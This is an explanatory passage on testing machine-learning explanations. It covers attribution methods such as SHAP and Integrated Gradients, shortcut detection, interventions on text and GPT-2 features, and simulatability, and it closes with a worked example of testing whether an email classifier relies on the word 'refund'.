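In all these tests the researcher knows the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know it. They trained image classifiers on data in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background marked one class. To confirm that a model used the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the marked class. They called a model "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

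They then compared heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that is close to zero for unrelated images. Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 for a spurious model of dog breeds and 0.77 for a normal model, which ignores the tag. Plain gradients scored 0.71 and 0.76, respectively. A bright tag in these heatmaps is therefore little evidence that the model uses the tag. The gap for Integrated Gradients was wider on X-rays of hands, where it scored 0.67 for the spurious model and 0.46 for the normal one. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

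To test what users could detect with only images without the tag, the study compared the two models' heatmaps on those images. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the four methods, which is weak by the study's own scale, so the maps differed. But an auditor usually has only one model and no way to know what a normal map would look like. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from spurious and non-spurious models, so its more hopeful result has the same practical limit.

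Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a spurious model was 4. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, which average gradients over noisy copies of the image, it was 3, even among people the researchers had warned about possible spurious signals. Only the group given both this warning and a method that scores concepts named in advance rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. Explanations worked best for confirming a suspicion. They can also prompt one, as they did with the aeroplane padding, but the evidence in that case came from changing the images.

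### Changing the feature

Planting tests the method on a model built for the purpose, whereas an intervention tests the claim on the model the analyst wants to describe. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, intervened by cutting the source tag out of a horse photograph. For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combines interventions with two less demanding checks.

Their main task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The researchers then proceed in three stages:

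- **Replication.** They look for patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and keep those that show the same association in another part.
- **Counter-evidence.** They take examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should wrongly choose the associated label more often here than for examples without the pattern.
- **Editing.** A language model rewrites each example to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. A program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The researchers count a pattern as used if its removal lowers the probability of the associated label by a clear margin.

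Ten patterns reached the final stage. The edits confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, so the two models had learned different shortcuts from the same data. One pattern failed for both models, although the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when it was present. It combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. This failure shows that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong pattern in the data.

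Words that clearly predicted the sentiment of film reviews failed every editing test, 0 of 5 in one data set and 0 of 8 in another. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words express what the classifier should detect. But the edits also had to preserve the sentiment. If "superb" replaces "excellent" and the prediction stays the same, the classifier doesn't need the word "excellent", though it may depend entirely on praise. Before choosing an edit, an analyst has to decide whether "relies on a word" means relying on that particular word or on the meaning it expresses.

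Edits also don't always preserve the correct label. In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 did. When several patterns occurred together, the language model usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper bound on the effect of each pattern. No rewrite can hold everything else in a sentence fixed.

### Sentiment features inside GPT-2

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Samuel Xie and Noura Al-Moubayed used interventions to compare individual attributions with their global average. The features they studied are the outputs of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any given text. Researchers hope each number represents one recognisable concept.

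Xie and Al-Moubayed used an autoencoder to produce 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features. The linear probe was 76.1% accurate and the other, a small neural network, was 73.5% accurate. They explained the probes with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. To measure the features' real effects, they changed one feature at a time in GPT-2, either setting it to zero (ablation) or increasing it (steering), and measured the change in how strongly GPT-2 favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

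For each of 100 sentences, they ablated the 20 features with the largest SHAP values in that sentence and the 20 with the largest global averages. The table shows the average rank correlation between SHAP values and the measured effects of ablation. "Importance" compares only their sizes, while "direction" also includes their signs.

| Comparison | Per-example SHAP | Global average |
|---|---|---|
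| Linear probe, importance, all features | +0.414 | −0.269 |
| Linear probe, importance, active features | +0.202 | +0.285 |
| Linear probe, direction, active features | +0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural probe, importance, active features | +0.077 | +0.371 |
| Neural probe, direction, active features | +0.094 | −0.438 |

Per-example scores appear far better in the first row, mostly because they reflect which features are active. Most features with a high global average are inactive in any one sentence, so setting them to zero has no effect. Among active features, the per-example scores' advantage in importance disappears for the linear probe and reverses for the neural one. Their advantage in direction remains, and they did better than the global average on 88% and 92% of sentences.

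Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. The zero-mean property of SHAP values probably explains this. The 2,000 explained sentences and 100 reference sentences were random samples of the same reviews, so for the linear probe a feature's signed mean is mostly sampling error, and its sign is arbitrary.

A separate test supports this explanation. When the researchers steered 116 features across many sentences, the linear probe's plain weights predicted the direction of the effects fairly well (a correlation of 0.410), but the signed mean SHAP values did not (−0.054). The features therefore did have a general direction, which was lost when the SHAP values were averaged. The −0.311 in the table looks worse than chance, but every sentence uses the same list of averages, so a single unlucky reference sample could have produced it. Redrawing the reference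 sentences would show whether it did.

The study also tested the common assumption that explanations are more trustworthy when different methods agree. For the neural probe, the importance rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the steering effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of them predicted the direction of those effects. The methods can share an error because they explain the same probe relative to the same reference data.

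In a last experiment, the researchers changed the sentiment themselves, either by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or by deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence. They then tested whether the attributions picked out the features whose activation had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other feature, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.792 for added sentiment and 0.520 for deleted sentiment.

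Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position may also matter, because the study takes the features from the end of the sentence, right next to an inserted clause, while a deleted word can come from anywhere. Whatever the cause, an absence can determine a prediction and leave little trace in the attributions, as with the missing name "John", where the explanation had no word to highlight.

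This small study covers one old model, one layer and one task. When the researchers drew 20 features at random instead of using all 116, none of their 150 tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In addition, the attributions describe the probes, while the effects come from GPT-2. A probe may use a feature that correlates with sentiment but that GPT-2 does not use to predict the next word. The low correlations therefore reflect shortcomings of the probes as well as of the attributions.

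### Predicting new behaviour

If a summary is true, it should help someone predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this simulatability, and increasingly use language models instead of people as the predictors. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such a test goes wrong.

In one test, language models were given explanations of a text classifier and asked to predict its output for new texts, half of which it had misclassified. A predictor that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet predictors that had seen only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several data sets, so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors, probably because the same texts misled them. Adding explanations improved the scores only slightly for three of the four language models,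 and for the fourth the pattern reversed. The clearest gains came on a task with easily confused emotions, which the predictors couldn't simply solve themselves.

If the class names are hidden behind labels such as "Class 1", an explanation can score well by revealing which class is which. When Poché and colleagues tested "explanations" that only named the predicted class, these beat every real method. They recommend including such explanations as a baseline, testing on more of the model's errors and using several predictors. Their own predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

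Explanations do not always help stronger predictors, though. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied explanations that language models write of their own behaviour. Models trained to explain themselves wrote explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The form of an explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) told a predictor which part of a passage had most influenced a model's answer to one question, then asked it to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming the most influential word changed it by about one point at most, and lowered it for two of the three models. This is discouraging for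 word lists, though the task was question answering, not classification.

They also introduced a control in which the predictor receives an explanation from a different model. Step-by-step reasoning written by a Llama model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. An analyst can apply the same control to a word list. If a list from another classifier, or a list of words common in the class, predicts the outputs equally well, the original list provides no information specific to its model.

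### From a word list to a tested claim

Suppose a company uses a classifier to find complaints in its emails. An analyst averages KernelSHAP values over 5,000 emails, and "refund" has the third-highest signed mean. The analyst wants to report that the classifier relies on this word.

The report should first explain how the number was produced. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. Here is an invented example for this case.

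| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Email classifier; log odds of "complaint", averaged over emails that contain the word |
| Features and display | Whole words, with signs kept |
| Reference | The same email with every word masked |
| Meaning of a missing word | A mask replaces it |
| Sampling design | 2,000 sets of words per email |
| Axioms | Scores add up to the difference from the fully masked email |
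| Approximation error | The average for "refund" varies by 0.03 between random seeds |
| Sanity check | "Refund" leaves the top 100 when the weights are random |
| Faithfulness and stability | Removal scores on other emails; variation between repeated runs |
| Known failure modes | Masked emails are off-data inputs; "refund" often occurs with "late" |

Sarpong and Commey offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and wrote it for explanations of single predictions. Authors who follow it must state whether they aggregated the scores, but they don't have to test the general claim. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading an attribution as the change in output that changing the feature would cause. An average of +0.8 for "refund" doesn't mean that removing the word would lower the log odds by 0.8.

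**A stated quantity.** The analyst first has to say what "relies on" means. *φ-Table* points out that a feature can be important and still have no stable direction, so the claim should specify both a direction and a size. If the question is whether the classifier reacts to the word itself and not to the topic, a suitable quantity is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)-f(x')\;\big|\;W\in x\big],$$

where $W$ is "refund", $f$ is the probability of "complaint", and $x'$ is the email with "reimbursement" in place of "refund". Before looking at any results, the analyst decides that the claim requires $\Delta$ to be at least 0.05 on next month's emails.

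**A held-out check** uses the new emails, 400 of which contain "refund" but are not complaints, such as messages of thanks. The classifier labels 22% of these as complaints, compared with 6% of the other harmless emails. Relying on the word would produce this difference, and the analyst can check for it without editing any emails. But emails about refunds also tend to mention late parcels, which could explain the difference.

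The analyst therefore intervenes by replacing the word in 200 of the new emails, and a colleague confirms that the meaning hasn't changed. The probability of "complaint" falls by 0.12 on average. As a control, the analyst replaces another noun in each email with an equally rare synonym, which lowers the probability by 0.02. The average difference is 0.10. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.30 across emails, the standard error is $0.30/\sqrt{200}\approx0.02$ and the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.14, so the claim passes.

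The analyst should also test insertions, since insertions and deletions gave such different results in GPT-2. The analyst could add "Thanks for the refund" to harmless emails and compare the effect with that of adding "Thanks for the parcel". This would show whether "refund" can push the classifier towards "complaint" even in a friendly sentence.

If replacing the word had changed nothing, the analyst could not have concluded that the classifier ignores it. Suppose the classifier flags any email that contains "refund" or "unacceptable". An email with both words is still flagged if only one is replaced. To detect this, the analyst would have to replace both words together or look at emails that contain only one of them.

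An average that passes the test can also hide variation between groups. Suppose 50 of the 200 emails have fewer than 20 words, and the difference is 0.34 for these and 0.02 for the other 150. The overall average is still 0.10, but it describes neither group. Because the analyst noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, they need to test it on new emails. If another 100 short emails give a difference of 0.29, the analyst can report that the classifier relies on "refund" in short emails and hardly at all in longer ones.
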